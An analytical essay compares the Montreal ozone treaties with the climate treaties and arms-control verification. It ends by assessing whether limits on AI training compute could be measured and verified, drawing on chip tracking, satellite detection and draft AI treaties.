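Cutting CFCs was worth 65 times its cost to the United States even if no other country did it, so there was hardly a free-rider problem to solve. Kyoto would have cost the United States 27 times what it gained even if everyone complied, so perfect verification would not have made it attractive. The two halves of the table use dollars of slightly different years, but this makes no difference to a contrast this large.

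Kyoto's benefits in the table were small partly because the treaty required small cuts from a minority of countries, so they do not show that preventing climate change is a bad investment. A treaty covering all countries would have cost more and achieved far more. The causation may also run both ways, since governments that expected little from a climate treaty may have negotiated a weaker one.

Expected losses were also very uneven. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that 2.5 °C of warming would cost India 4.9% of its income and Africa 3.9%, but the United States less than 0.5% and China about 0.2%. Russia would gain slightly. The two countries whose cooperation mattered most therefore appeared to have little to lose. If Dimitrov is right that governments act on what they know about cross-border consequences, this knowledge gave several of them a reason to hold back.

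Newer research may overturn those numbers. Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, estimated that each degree of global warming lowers world income by 12%, about six times more than previous estimates. They compared past changes in global temperature with later economic growth, whereas most earlier work used local temperatures, which are less closely linked to extreme weather. By their estimate, a country as large as the United States would gain from cutting its emissions even if no other country did. Economists have not settled how large the damage is, but the answer matters more to national self-interest than more precise carbon dioxide measurements would.

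This gives some support to people who think measurement matters, because the rise in temperature is well measured but its effect on people's incomes is not. But states agreed to a treaty on ozone despite uncertainty about the harm from ozone loss, since the benefits far exceeded the cost on any estimate.

Having many sources does not by itself rule out a strong treaty, though it is another common explanation for why the climate treaty is weaker. Billions of people burn fuel, keep cattle or clear land, but a great many people also owned refrigerators, and governments dealt with that by limiting production of the chemicals inside them. They could in principle do the same for fossil fuels. According to the research group InfluenceMap, the coal, oil, gas and cement of just 36 companies accounted for half of the world's fossil CO2 emissions in 2023. Counting their output would be easy. But coal,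 oil and gas still supply about four fifths of the world's energy, some of the largest producers are states, and a company that extracts oil has far more to lose than DuPont did when it gave up one line of chemicals.

The climate treaties also lack Montreal's restrictions on trade with non-members. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) found in a model that countries would abandon any ambitious agreement that did not penalise outsiders, but that a small uniform tariff on non-members' goods could hold a large group together. The European Union has gone some way towards this by making importers of products such as steel and cement liable, since January 2026, for a charge on the carbon emitted in making them. A general ban on trade would be much harder to threaten, because almost every product takes some fossil fuel to make.

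### Two degrees is a negotiated number

Governments negotiated the temperature goals, although the goals can look like measured thresholds for disaster. Nordhaus suggested in the 1970s that warming of more than 2 or 3 °C would take the climate outside the range of the past several hundred thousand years. European ministers endorsed 2 °C in 1996, and other governments accepted it at Copenhagen in 2009 and Cancún in 2010. Small island states, for whom 2 °C meant losing land to the sea, pressed for 1.5 °C and got it into the Paris text. Governments waited until then to ask the IPCC for a full comparison of the two levels, which it published in 2018.

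*A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (Knutti et al., 2016) observed that no scientific assessment had ever defended 2 °C as a safe level. Scientists can estimate the damage at each temperature, but deciding how much is acceptable is a value judgement. UNEP's latest summary likewise stresses that passing 1.5 °C does not bring "a single uniform state of risk", since each further fraction of a degree adds to the risk.

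Parts of the climate probably have thresholds beyond which they would change abruptly or irreversibly, but scientists do not know exactly where those thresholds lie. *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay et al., 2022) puts the threshold for the Greenland ice sheet at 1.5 °C of warming, with a range of 0.8 to 3.0 °C. For the Atlantic current that warms Europe, the range is 1.4 to 8 °C. These ranges are more like the wide ones under which cooperation collapsed in the laboratory than the narrow ones under which it survived.

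The political scientist David Victor and the physicist Charles Kennel argued in *Nature* in 2014 that governments should drop the 2 °C goal, which they thought was effectively unachievable and let politicians pretend to be acting. They also objected to temperature as a measure, because the surface had warmed little since 1998 while the oceans, which take up over 90% of the extra heat, had kept warming. Nor could any particular government work out from a global temperature what it should do. They proposed tracking several "vital signs", including CO2 concentrations and the heat content of the oceans.

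Stefan Rahmstorf, a climate scientist in Potsdam, replied that averaging surface temperature over a longer period removes short-term fluctuations, and that surface temperature is closely related to the effects people care about, such as heatwaves and melting ice. He considered ocean heat content a poor target because the deep water would keep warming for centuries after the surface stopped warming.

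Rahmstorf was right about the measurement. The apparent pause in warming ended soon afterwards, and at the rate Forster gives, human-caused warming will pass 1.5 °C in about five years. A CO2 target would also have problems, because other gases and air pollution affect the temperature too. Rasmussen uses 450 ppm as a stand-in for 1.5 °C and expects the world to reach it in late 2033, probably some years after the temperature reaches 1.5 °C.

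Victor and Kennel have the stronger political argument. UNEP now considers it too late to avoid overshooting 1.5 °C, and no state has broken a legal limit along the way. A concentration target would not have fixed this, because it is also a collective figure. Any global goal needs a further agreement on who cuts how much, and governments gave up negotiating one after Kyoto.

### The same threat, with fewer gases

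Ten months after adopting the Paris Agreement, many of the same governments met in Kigali, Rwanda, and accepted binding limits on one family of greenhouse gases, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs had replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. A tonne of HFC-134a causes as much warming over a century as about 1,400 tonnes of CO2. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but the Kigali Amendment added them to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects it.

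This is the closest climate diplomacy comes to a controlled comparison, because the threat, the decade and most of the states were the same. Better measurement cannot explain the stricter result, since the IPCC considers emissions of fluorinated gases considerably less certain than those of fossil CO2. Campaigners most often cited a model forecast that up to half a degree of warming would be avoided by 2100.

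Micronesia and Mauritius first proposed the amendment in 2009. Officials of the 1992 convention objected that HFCs were their responsibility, but their treaty addressed emissions through voluntary measures, while the Montreal Protocol could limit production. The protocol also had a fund for developing countries and decades of experience with the same industry. Companies such as Honeywell and Chemours, DuPont's successor in this business, already sold substitutes and supported the limits. In 2022 the US Senate approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27, and the United States was still a party to it when it left the Paris Agreement.

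The schedule applies to each country's production and consumption of HFCs, weighted by their warming effect.

| Countries | Limits now in force | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 40% below baseline since 2024 | 70% in 2029, 85% in 2036 |
| China and most other developing countries | Freeze since 2024 | 10% in 2029, 80% in 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | None yet | Freeze in 2028, 85% in 2047 |

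By January 2026, 172 states had ratified the amendment, and a ban on trading HFCs with states that have not joined starts in 2033. But most of the cuts are still to come, and even the freeze leaves developing countries room to increase their use of HFCs. Each country's baseline is its recent HFC use plus 65% of its old allowance for HCFCs, the previous generation of refrigerants. World emissions of fluorinated gases were still rising in 2025, according to UNEP's summary. The unexplained HFC-23 in the atmosphere is another reason not to call the amendment a success yet.

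In the Kigali Amendment, governments that would not accept binding limits on CO2 accepted them on HFCs, another cause of the same warming. HFCs had affordable substitutes, few producers, willing companies and an existing treaty. Because they had all these advantages at once, it is unclear from this case which mattered most.

### Has reporting achieved more than its legal force suggests?

Defenders of the Paris Agreement argue that it has achieved more than its weak obligations suggest. When states adopted it, UNEP projected 3 to 3.5 °C of warming, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*, and the latest projections are lower. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports that UNEP credits the agreement with a key role in this decline and in the growth of renewable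 energy. World emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 but have grown by only 0.8% a year since 2016, and 63 countries reduced theirs over the past decade.

It is hard to tell how much of this the Paris Agreement caused. Solar and wind power spread faster than even optimistic forecasts, largely because they became cheap, and countries might have built them anyway. The projections also change when UNEP changes its methods. Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* reports that a third of the 0.3 °C improvement between the 2024 and 2025 reports came from a new calculation.

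Research on Kyoto has the same difficulty, since nobody can observe what emissions would have been without the treaty. Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol: Empirical evidence of a hidden success*, built a comparison from countries without emissions limits and estimated that the treaty had lowered members' emissions by about 7%. Almer and Winkler (2017) used a similar method and found very little evidence of any effect.

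The evidence is better for laws that use measurements to regulate emitters inside countries. The EU began its emissions trading system in 2005, partly to meet its Kyoto limit. Power stations and factories must measure their emissions, have an independent verifier check them and hand in a permit for each tonne, or pay a fine of €100 a tonne. These obligations were strict even though the international agreement was weak or temporary. By 2024 the regulated plants' emissions were about half the 2005 level. Dechezleprêtre, Nachtigall and Venmans (2023) compared regulated plants with similar unregulated ones and attributed a cut of about 10% to the system between 2005 and 2012, when permits were mostly cheap.

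The Paris Agreement relies on publicity. In survey experiments with Americans, Tingley and Tomz (2022) found that criticism from foreign countries increased public support for keeping the country's climate promises. The criticism worked best against a government that had partly complied and less well against one that had done nothing. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested the agreement's review of pledges in a laboratory game and found that it did more to raise players' pledges than to raise what they paid.

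Reporting also depends on governments, which may stop supporting it. In 2025 the United States failed to submit its annual emissions inventory to the UN for the first time, and an environmental group had to obtain the document under a freedom of information law. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Atmospheric carbon dioxide hits record 431 ppm* that the Mauna Loa Observatory faces funding cuts. The US government also asked UNEP to remove US data from the 2025 Emissions Gap Report, according to e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, called this "obviously impossible" because there is only one atmosphere.

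## Do treaties and measurement always go together?

States have left some well-measured problems without a treaty and have signed treaties whose terms nobody could check. The table sorts several cases by whether states could measure the danger or the activity behind it, and whether they accepted a binding limit or ban.

| | Binding treaty in force | No binding treaty in force |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | Nuclear tests in the air (1963), missile launchers (1972), sulphur emissions in Europe (1985) | Forest loss, all nuclear tests (1996 treaty) |
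| Little or no measurement | Biological weapons (1972), deployed US and Russian warheads (2002) | Small underground nuclear tests in 1963, warheads in storage |

Ozone belongs in the top left cell. Climate belongs in the top left or top right, depending on whether one counts the Kyoto Protocol. The exceptions to the popular lesson are in the top right and bottom left cells.

### Well measured, but no treaty

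The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization has published surveys of the world's forests since 1948. Its survey for 1990 estimated that the tropics were losing 15.4 million hectares a year, an area larger than Greece. Many of the figures came from governments that defined "forest" in different ways, but hardly anyone doubted that forests were disappearing quickly. Yet at the Rio summit in 1992, governments failed to agree on a convention and adopted a statement of principles with no legal force. Eight more years of talks produced the UN Forum on Forests, which has no power to limit logging or clearing. A separate treaty promotes the trade in tropical timber but does not cap it.

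Dimitrov compared this failure with the success of the ozone talks. Forest negotiators knew more about the extent of the loss, and about causes such as farming, logging and road-building, than the Montreal negotiators had known about ozone. This suggests that those two kinds of knowledge did not decide the outcome. The forest negotiators lacked solid information about how clearing in one country harmed others. Most of the well-established damage is local: soil washes away, rivers silt up and villagers lose their firewood. Forest loss also releases carbon and destroys species, which could matter to everyone. But in the 1990s estimates of the carbon varied widely, and nobody could say how many species were vanishing or how their loss would harm distant countries. A government could therefore treat its forests as its own affair. Dimitrov later extended the comparison to acid rain, on which states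 agreed, and coral reefs, on which they did not.

The two cases also differ in cost. Replacing CFCs threatened one line of chemicals, whereas protecting forests would have restricted farming, timber exports and settlement across whole countries. Malaysia and India, which led the opposition in Rio, regarded forests as national resources and might have objected just as strongly even with perfect data on the harm to other countries. Scientists now attribute roughly a tenth of the world's CO2 emissions to changes in land use, mainly deforestation, so there is much less doubt that clearing forests affects other countries. Yet when more than 140 governments promised in 2021 to end forest loss by 2030, they again did so in a non-binding declaration. Dimitrov may be right that a treaty requires information about cross-border harm, but such information has not been enough to produce one for forests.

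The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has far better instruments behind it. More than 300 stations pick up vibrations in the ground, the sea and the air, or sample the air for radioactive material. They send their raw data to Vienna, where every state that has signed the treaty can use it. Yahav and colleagues note that the network identified all six North Korean tests, from 2006 to 2017. None of the six broke the treaty, because North Korea has never signed it and it is not in force. It takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) counted eight that had not, and Russia became the ninth when it withdrew its ratification later that year.

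The rule about the 44 states makes the treaty look less popular than it is. Almost 180 states have ratified it. Under most treaties' rules, it would have entered into force long ago, though it would not have bound several of the states most likely to test.

The US case is a fairly direct test of whether better measurement persuades a reluctant government to join a treaty. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents argued, among other things, that small or muffled explosions could escape detection, and much of the monitoring network did not yet exist. Governments have since built most of it, and budgeted about $100 million for verification in 2020, but the United States still has not ratified the treaty. Some senators also worried about whether old warheads would keep working without tests, which better monitoring cannot resolve.

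### Treaties that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans states from developing, making or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons, but it provides for no inspections. Inspectors would also struggle to decide what to count, since the same fermenters can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and a small sample can quickly grow into a large stock. States joined anyway, and the treaty had 187 members by the time Wasil, Barnett and colleagues reviewed its record in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024).

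The United States gave up little by joining, because President Nixon had already renounced the country's biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union also joined, but secretly built an enormous weapons programme. Wasil and colleagues write that an organisation called Biopreparat employed over 50,000 people between 1973 and 1991, produced anthrax and smallpox in huge quantities, and prepared some of these agents for use on intercontinental missiles. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when two of its senior scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. The lack of inspections also made the Soviet side suspicious. Alibek later wrote that he had been convinced the Americans had a secret programme until he toured their former facilities in 1991.

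Measurement was therefore not necessary for signing, or even for nearly universal membership. But without it, the other members could not tell that one of the treaty's most powerful parties was ignoring it. Outsiders cannot tell how often states cheat on unverified treaties, because they know only about the violations that someone exposed. It is also unclear whether inspections would have stopped the Soviet Union. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, yet Syria went on using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013.

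Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent much of the 1990s working on inspection rules, which the United States rejected in 2001. It argued that a country could still hide banned work at sites it did not have to declare, and it worried that inspectors would expose companies' secrets. A government may reasonably prefer no inspections to ones that reveal its secrets without catching violators.

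States have relied on trust in other areas as well. The UN keeps a register of objects launched into space, but Yahav and colleagues note that states register them late and describe military satellites vaguely. In 2002 the United States and Russia agreed to a treaty reducing their deployed warheads, those ready for launch. The treaty had no verification of its own, and its limit officially applied for a single day. Inspections under an older treaty covered part of the period. After that, American intelligence agencies did not expect to verify Russian compliance with confidence, but they thought Russia would comply anyway because a larger arsenal cost too much. Baker quotes the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis, who called the treaty "domestic political theater". States can do without verification when each already wants to do what the treaty requires.

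### Banning what others can detect

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Each side could detect most of these tests from far away, but a small underground explosion was hard to tell from an earthquake. To settle doubtful cases, the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union feared spying and offered no more than three, so the negotiators left underground tests out of the ban.

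This comes close to a controlled comparison, because the same governments made both decisions at the same time about the same weapons. But detection was not the only difference. Tests in the air spread radioactive fallout, which scientists were finding in milk and children's teeth, so the public wanted them stopped. Weapons designers could also continue their work underground. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. Most of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests took place after the ban, mainly underground.

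A dispute about measurement more clearly delayed a later treaty. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States did not ratify the agreement for 16 years, partly because they disagreed over how to calculate an explosion's size from its seismic waves. Waves from the main Soviet site weakened less underground than those from Nevada, so a formula based on American tests overestimated the size of Soviet ones. In 1988 scientists from both countries measured explosions together at each other's sites. The governments then agreed on new procedures, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

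Arms treaties have also tended to limit things that a rival can see. The first US-Soviet agreement on offensive nuclear weapons, in 1972, limited missile launchers because satellites could photograph a missile silo but not a warhead stored in a warehouse. The Soviet Union had refused inspections, so each side could check the other only with satellites and other instruments of its own.

The agreement put no limit on the number of warheads per missile. By 1975 the United States had replaced older single-warhead missiles with 550 missiles that carried three warheads each. This added 1,100 warheads without adding a launcher. Launcher counts were well suited to verification but were a poor guide to how much destruction each side could cause. Later treaties reduced the problem. START I, signed in 1991, assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, so a count of missiles also gave a total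 for warheads. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, inspectors counted the warheads on individual missiles. Neither treaty limited warheads in storage.

Yahav and colleagues argue that measurement has often come before agreement. Governments built satellites for spying, for example, and only later promised in a treaty not to interfere with each other's. But Baker points out that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems replaced a weaker one. The Soviet Union refused all inspections in 1972 but agreed in 1987 to let 30 American monitors live beside a missile factory. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at first checked little beyond the nuclear sites that governments declared, and it gained wider powers after Iraq came close to building a bomb at secret ones. Rough measurement was often enough to start with, and the treaties helped to produce something better, so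 a government that insisted on thorough verification before signing anything might never have got it.

Inspections can also end while states still observe the limits. Russia stopped allowing inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia and the United States both said they would stay within the treaty's limits. The treaty expired in February 2026.

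### Eighty treaties with ambitious goals

Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025), in *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?*, started with 696 environmental agreements rather than individual cases, which are easy to pick to suit an argument. They examined whether ambitious goals with no legal force, such as limiting warming to 1.5 °C, change what governments do. A goal qualified if it was specific, went well beyond existing policy and created no legal obligation. They removed 111 agreements that also set binding technical targets for the same purpose, because they could not have separated the effect of the goal from that of the obligation. This left 93 agreements. They then dropped those on small local problems, leaving 80 treaties in eight groups.

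| Problem | Goal | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | Protect people and nature from changes to the ozone layer | Binding cuts, which the goal may have helped to strengthen |
| Acid rain | Gradually reduce and prevent air pollution | Binding cuts, with at most a marginal effect of the goal on Britain |
| Oil from ships | End deliberate pollution | Equipment rules, but probably not because of the goal |
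| Climate before Paris | Prevent dangerous interference with the climate | No agreement on how to divide the cuts |
| Sea fishing | Conserve fish stocks for the long term | Little monitoring or enforcement |
| Haze in Southeast Asia | Prevent and monitor smoke from fires | Slow and weak action |
| Desertification | Combat it, especially in Africa | Little change in policy |
| Plant pests | Stop them spreading | Over 100 of 186 members not yet reporting by 2010 |

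Benveniste and colleagues counted policy as changed only if governments set up indicators and procedures for measuring progress and also adopted costly measures beyond what they would have done anyway. They included the first requirement because they presumed that states are unlikely to pursue a target they cannot monitor. That is reasonable, but the study cannot test whether measurement matters, because measurement is part of its definition of success.

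The main result, that goals may have mattered in only two of eight groups, is also about how the goals were worded. The other treaties may still have had effects, as the equipment rules for oil tankers show. The researchers also coded goals as "specific" generously. They kept goals in the top two of four categories, but neither "combat desertification" nor the ozone goal gives a government a number to reach.

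Acid rain shows how measurement can divide governments. Sulphur dioxide from burning coal drifts across Europe and comes down as acid on lakes and forests. Under a convention signed in 1979, scientists used monitoring stations and weather models to estimate how much of each country's pollution landed on the others. In 1985 about twenty governments agreed to cut their emissions by 30%, and they met the target. But most West European members had already committed to large cuts, and France expected much of its reduction to come from new nuclear power stations.

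Britain, the largest foreign source of the acid falling on southern Scandinavia, refused to sign. It exported far more pollution than it received. Knowing this gave Norway a reason to demand a treaty and Britain a reason to stay out, much as the idea of a veil of uncertainty would suggest. Britain began to change its position in 1986. Benveniste and colleagues list several possible reasons, including clearer science, growing support for environmental parties, pressure from neighbours and the arrival of natural gas from the North Sea. In 1994 Britain accepted a stricter agreement, which replaced the round figure of 30% for every country with a separate limit for each, based partly on how much acid the affected soils and lakes could absorb. Better measurement had made this more precise treaty possible, nine years after the first cuts.

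The haze over Southeast Asia is a difficult case for Dimitrov's theory. Smoke from fires in Indonesia drifts over Singapore and Malaysia, where people can see it and instruments record it, so everyone has information about the cross-border harm. The region's governments signed a treaty in 2002, but Indonesia did not ratify it until 2014, and the coordinating centre it called for did not open until 2023. Dimitrov could reply that such information is necessary but not sufficient. Still, information about the harm in Singapore does not reduce what it would cost Indonesia to stop the burning.

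### Do disasters lead to treaties?

Some people hope that an alarming event will produce agreement on AI where measurement has not. The newsletter that credited the ozone hole with creating urgency examined this hope by comparing the hole with two nuclear accidents and the COVID-19 pandemic. It concluded that a warning is more likely to produce an international agreement when a capable international body already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests align, and workable solutions are ready.

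The accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979 released very little radiation and did no harm abroad. It led to major reforms in the United States and a voluntary international programme of safety reviews, but no treaty. The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 spread radioactive material across much of Europe. Workers at a Swedish power station detected it two days later, and under Swedish pressure the Soviet government admitted the accident. Within five months states had adopted two binding conventions. They could move quickly because the IAEA already had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and both sides in the Cold War belonged to it.

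The Chernobyl conventions require states to notify others of an accident that could affect them, and set out procedures for requesting and giving help. Neither convention limits a quantity, such as the number of reactors or the radiation they may release. Governments give up very little by promising to warn their neighbours, so the speed of these talks is weak evidence about how quickly states would accept limits on something they value. Measurement helped to identify the source, but nobody had established the full harm when states signed, and estimates of the eventual deaths still vary widely. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl and led only to a non-binding action plan.

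COVID-19 did enormous harm in almost every country, and governments published counts of cases and deaths every day. The World Health Organization already existed to coordinate a response. Its members decided in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty and adopted one in May 2025, without the United States. The treaty gave the organisation no direct enforcement power and left the detailed rules on sharing dangerous pathogens for later. The newsletter attributes the difficulties largely to geopolitical rivalry, made worse by the dispute over whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory.

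Four main cases are far too few to establish five conditions. If each condition can be present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and these events cover at most four of them. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl differ in whether the harm crossed borders, but also in the size of the accident and the country responsible. "Aligned interests" is hard to judge independently of the result, because once governments have signed, it is easy to conclude that their interests matched. The newsletter chose its cases partly because people often mention them in debates about AI, and it derived the conditions from the same events it uses to support them. It does describe the result as a rough map, not a way to predict what will happen.

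Sorting famous treaties by whether anyone could measure the danger has similar faults, and it cannot show how much measurement raises the chances of agreement. Estimating that would require a list of all the dangers states might have negotiated about, including the ones they ignored. Benveniste and colleagues avoided choosing cases for their fame by starting with what they believe is a complete list of environmental agreements. But their list omits problems on which states never agreed, and they give forests as an example.

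## Can computing power do for AI what CFC production did for ozone?

Researchers who propose AI treaties most often want to limit *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They count it in floating-point operations (*FLOP*), each roughly one addition or multiplication. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that most would regulate models above a certain amount of training compute.

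Compute is an appealing target for AI governance for much the same reasons that CFC production appealed to the negotiators in Montreal. Training requires thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power, and cloud companies already meter the chips to bill their customers. Very few firms can make these chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, that three firms produce the fast memory they need, and that only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. CFCs also came from a fairly small number of companies. Training data and algorithms are much harder to count, and people can copy them at almost no cost.

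### Counting the operations

A common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Parameters* are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and *tokens* are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes

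6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Researchers often measure computing capacity in H100s, chips made by the American company Nvidia that can each perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed, which real training never quite reaches, 10,000 H100s would finish this run in about a week. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need more than 12 years.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements or ways to verify them. Four specify a limit on training compute. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a complete draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The other three are by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre.

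| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | A run of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | Banned |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None specified | Allowed |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Allowed |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Allowed |

Miotti and Aguirre also propose regulating how fast a group of chips can compute, so a developer with 10,000 H100s would still need a licence for the hardware.

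The highest ceiling is a thousand times the lowest, mainly because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and chose a low figure out of caution. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 existing models had already exceeded that figure. Like the 50% cut in CFCs, these numbers are thresholds for applying a rule, and no scientist has found that harm begins there.

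### What inspectors would have to find

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, every state would have 120 days to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to a declared site. Each state would also give an international body a register of those chips and update the register every 90 days. Before starting a run above 10²² FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the operations needed. Inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing at the site.

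New chips are the easiest to track because they come from few factories. A government could adapt the ozone treaty's formula for consumption by adding the chips its country makes and imports, then subtracting those it exports. But this would miss the chips already in use, which are like the CFCs still held in old foam. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is or what it is used for.

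Data centres with about 10,000 or more H100 chips can be reliably identified in satellite images, as long as nobody is trying to hide them. The smaller a data centre is below that size, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to identify smaller sites.

How much this matters depends on the treaty's ceiling. At full speed, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours but would take over three years to reach 10²⁷. A high ceiling is therefore easier to verify, because only a conspicuous facility could exceed it in a reasonable time, while a low one would require inspectors to check for much smaller sites as well. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of verification to fail as the ceiling is lowered.

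*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 technical methods for monitoring chips, verifying what developers report, or enforcing limits. These are four of the monitoring methods.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | How much computing each customer used | Usable now |
| Software that recognises training from power and network use | Whether chips are training a model | Usable now if the operator cooperates |
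| Identity checks on customers | Who is renting the chips | Needs some engineering |
| Tamper-resistant counters on chips | How many operations each chip performed | Needs research |

The recognition software identified AI training with 95% accuracy in tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work. Ansari found that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature. One estimate is that counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. By then more companies or countries may be making advanced chips, which would make the supply harder to control. Existing rules rely on the compute figures developers report, so they offer little practice in verification.

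*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends gaining that practice by enforcing American export controls. It rates remote video inspections of data centres as relatively established, but audits of the computing capacity that cloud companies supply to each customer as novel.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about sites that inspectors already know about. They think people on site, with cameras and with meters on the power and network cables, could control such a site today by switching off any chips whose use they can't verify. This is compatible with Ansari's ratings. Governments could probably start with crude, intrusive methods, as they did with nuclear weapons, and would need the immature technology mainly to make verification cheaper and less intrusive.

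### How quickly would they have to find it?

Scientists took five years to publish evidence of the illegal CFC-11, and the ozone layer could withstand the delay. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a situation in which delay would be much more dangerous. Two rival countries agree to stop improving their AI models but keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. One country begins the pause six months behind the other.

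If the lagging country secretly resumed work as soon as the pause began, it would need 12 months to close its six-month gap. Catching up takes longer than the gap itself because the country relies partly on copying the leader's advances, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. After two years of the pause, it would have more chips and could catch up in less than six months. The leader would then have less time to notice and respond, so both countries would need more intensive monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, this monitoring costs more than a country gains from the agreement after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

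Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the number of months is not a forecast. Still, the model shows why a limit on training may not be enough if the stock of chips keeps growing. Capping chip production would slow that growth, but only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such a cap.

### A measure that changes its meaning

Developers have found that models trained with more compute generally make fewer errors and can do more. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calls compute's link to capabilities and risks its most important feature as a basis for regulation, and perhaps its most controversial. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk". Compute is related to harm indirectly, through what a model can do, which is itself an imperfect guide to the harm the model will cause.

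The connection between compute and capability also changes over time. According to an estimate used by Scher and colleagues, better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, developers could reproduce a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today with 10²² FLOP in just over four years, and would no longer have to report the run under the draft treaty. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

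CFCs were much more predictable. A tonne of CFC-11 can destroy about as much ozone today as it could in 1987. Scientists have revised the treaty's weights for different chemicals, but only because they learned more about the chemicals' fixed properties. If each tonne had become three times as destructive every year, the benefit of the 50% cut would have disappeared in less than eight months.

Training compute also leaves out the work a model does when people use it, known as *inference*. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion for the model in the example. If the model writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers a question, it uses 100 times as much compute as it would for 1,000 tokens and may solve problems it would otherwise get wrong, but its training compute is the same. Scholefield and colleagues report disagreement over whether limits should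 count inference and the additional training after a model's main run.

Developers can also train one model on the answers of another, which is called *distillation*. The new model acquires some of the older one's abilities, often with far less training. A limit that counts only the compute used to train the new model leaves out the compute used to train the older one.

### Lower the limit, or use it as a filter?

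Supporters of compute limits know about these problems, and many want to lower the limits as algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the treaty's technical body could change a limit immediately for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous. Extending the change would require approval from both the United States and China. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol lets a two-thirds majority tighten existing limits for everyone.

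Lower limits on computing power would keep up with improvements in algorithms but would make violations harder to detect. Sixteen H100s could complete a run of 10²² FLOP in about a week, and such a small group of chips could be almost anywhere. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that would make AI more capable. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would have to judge what people were working on, which is closer to verifying a ban on biological weapons than to counting tonnes of CFCs.

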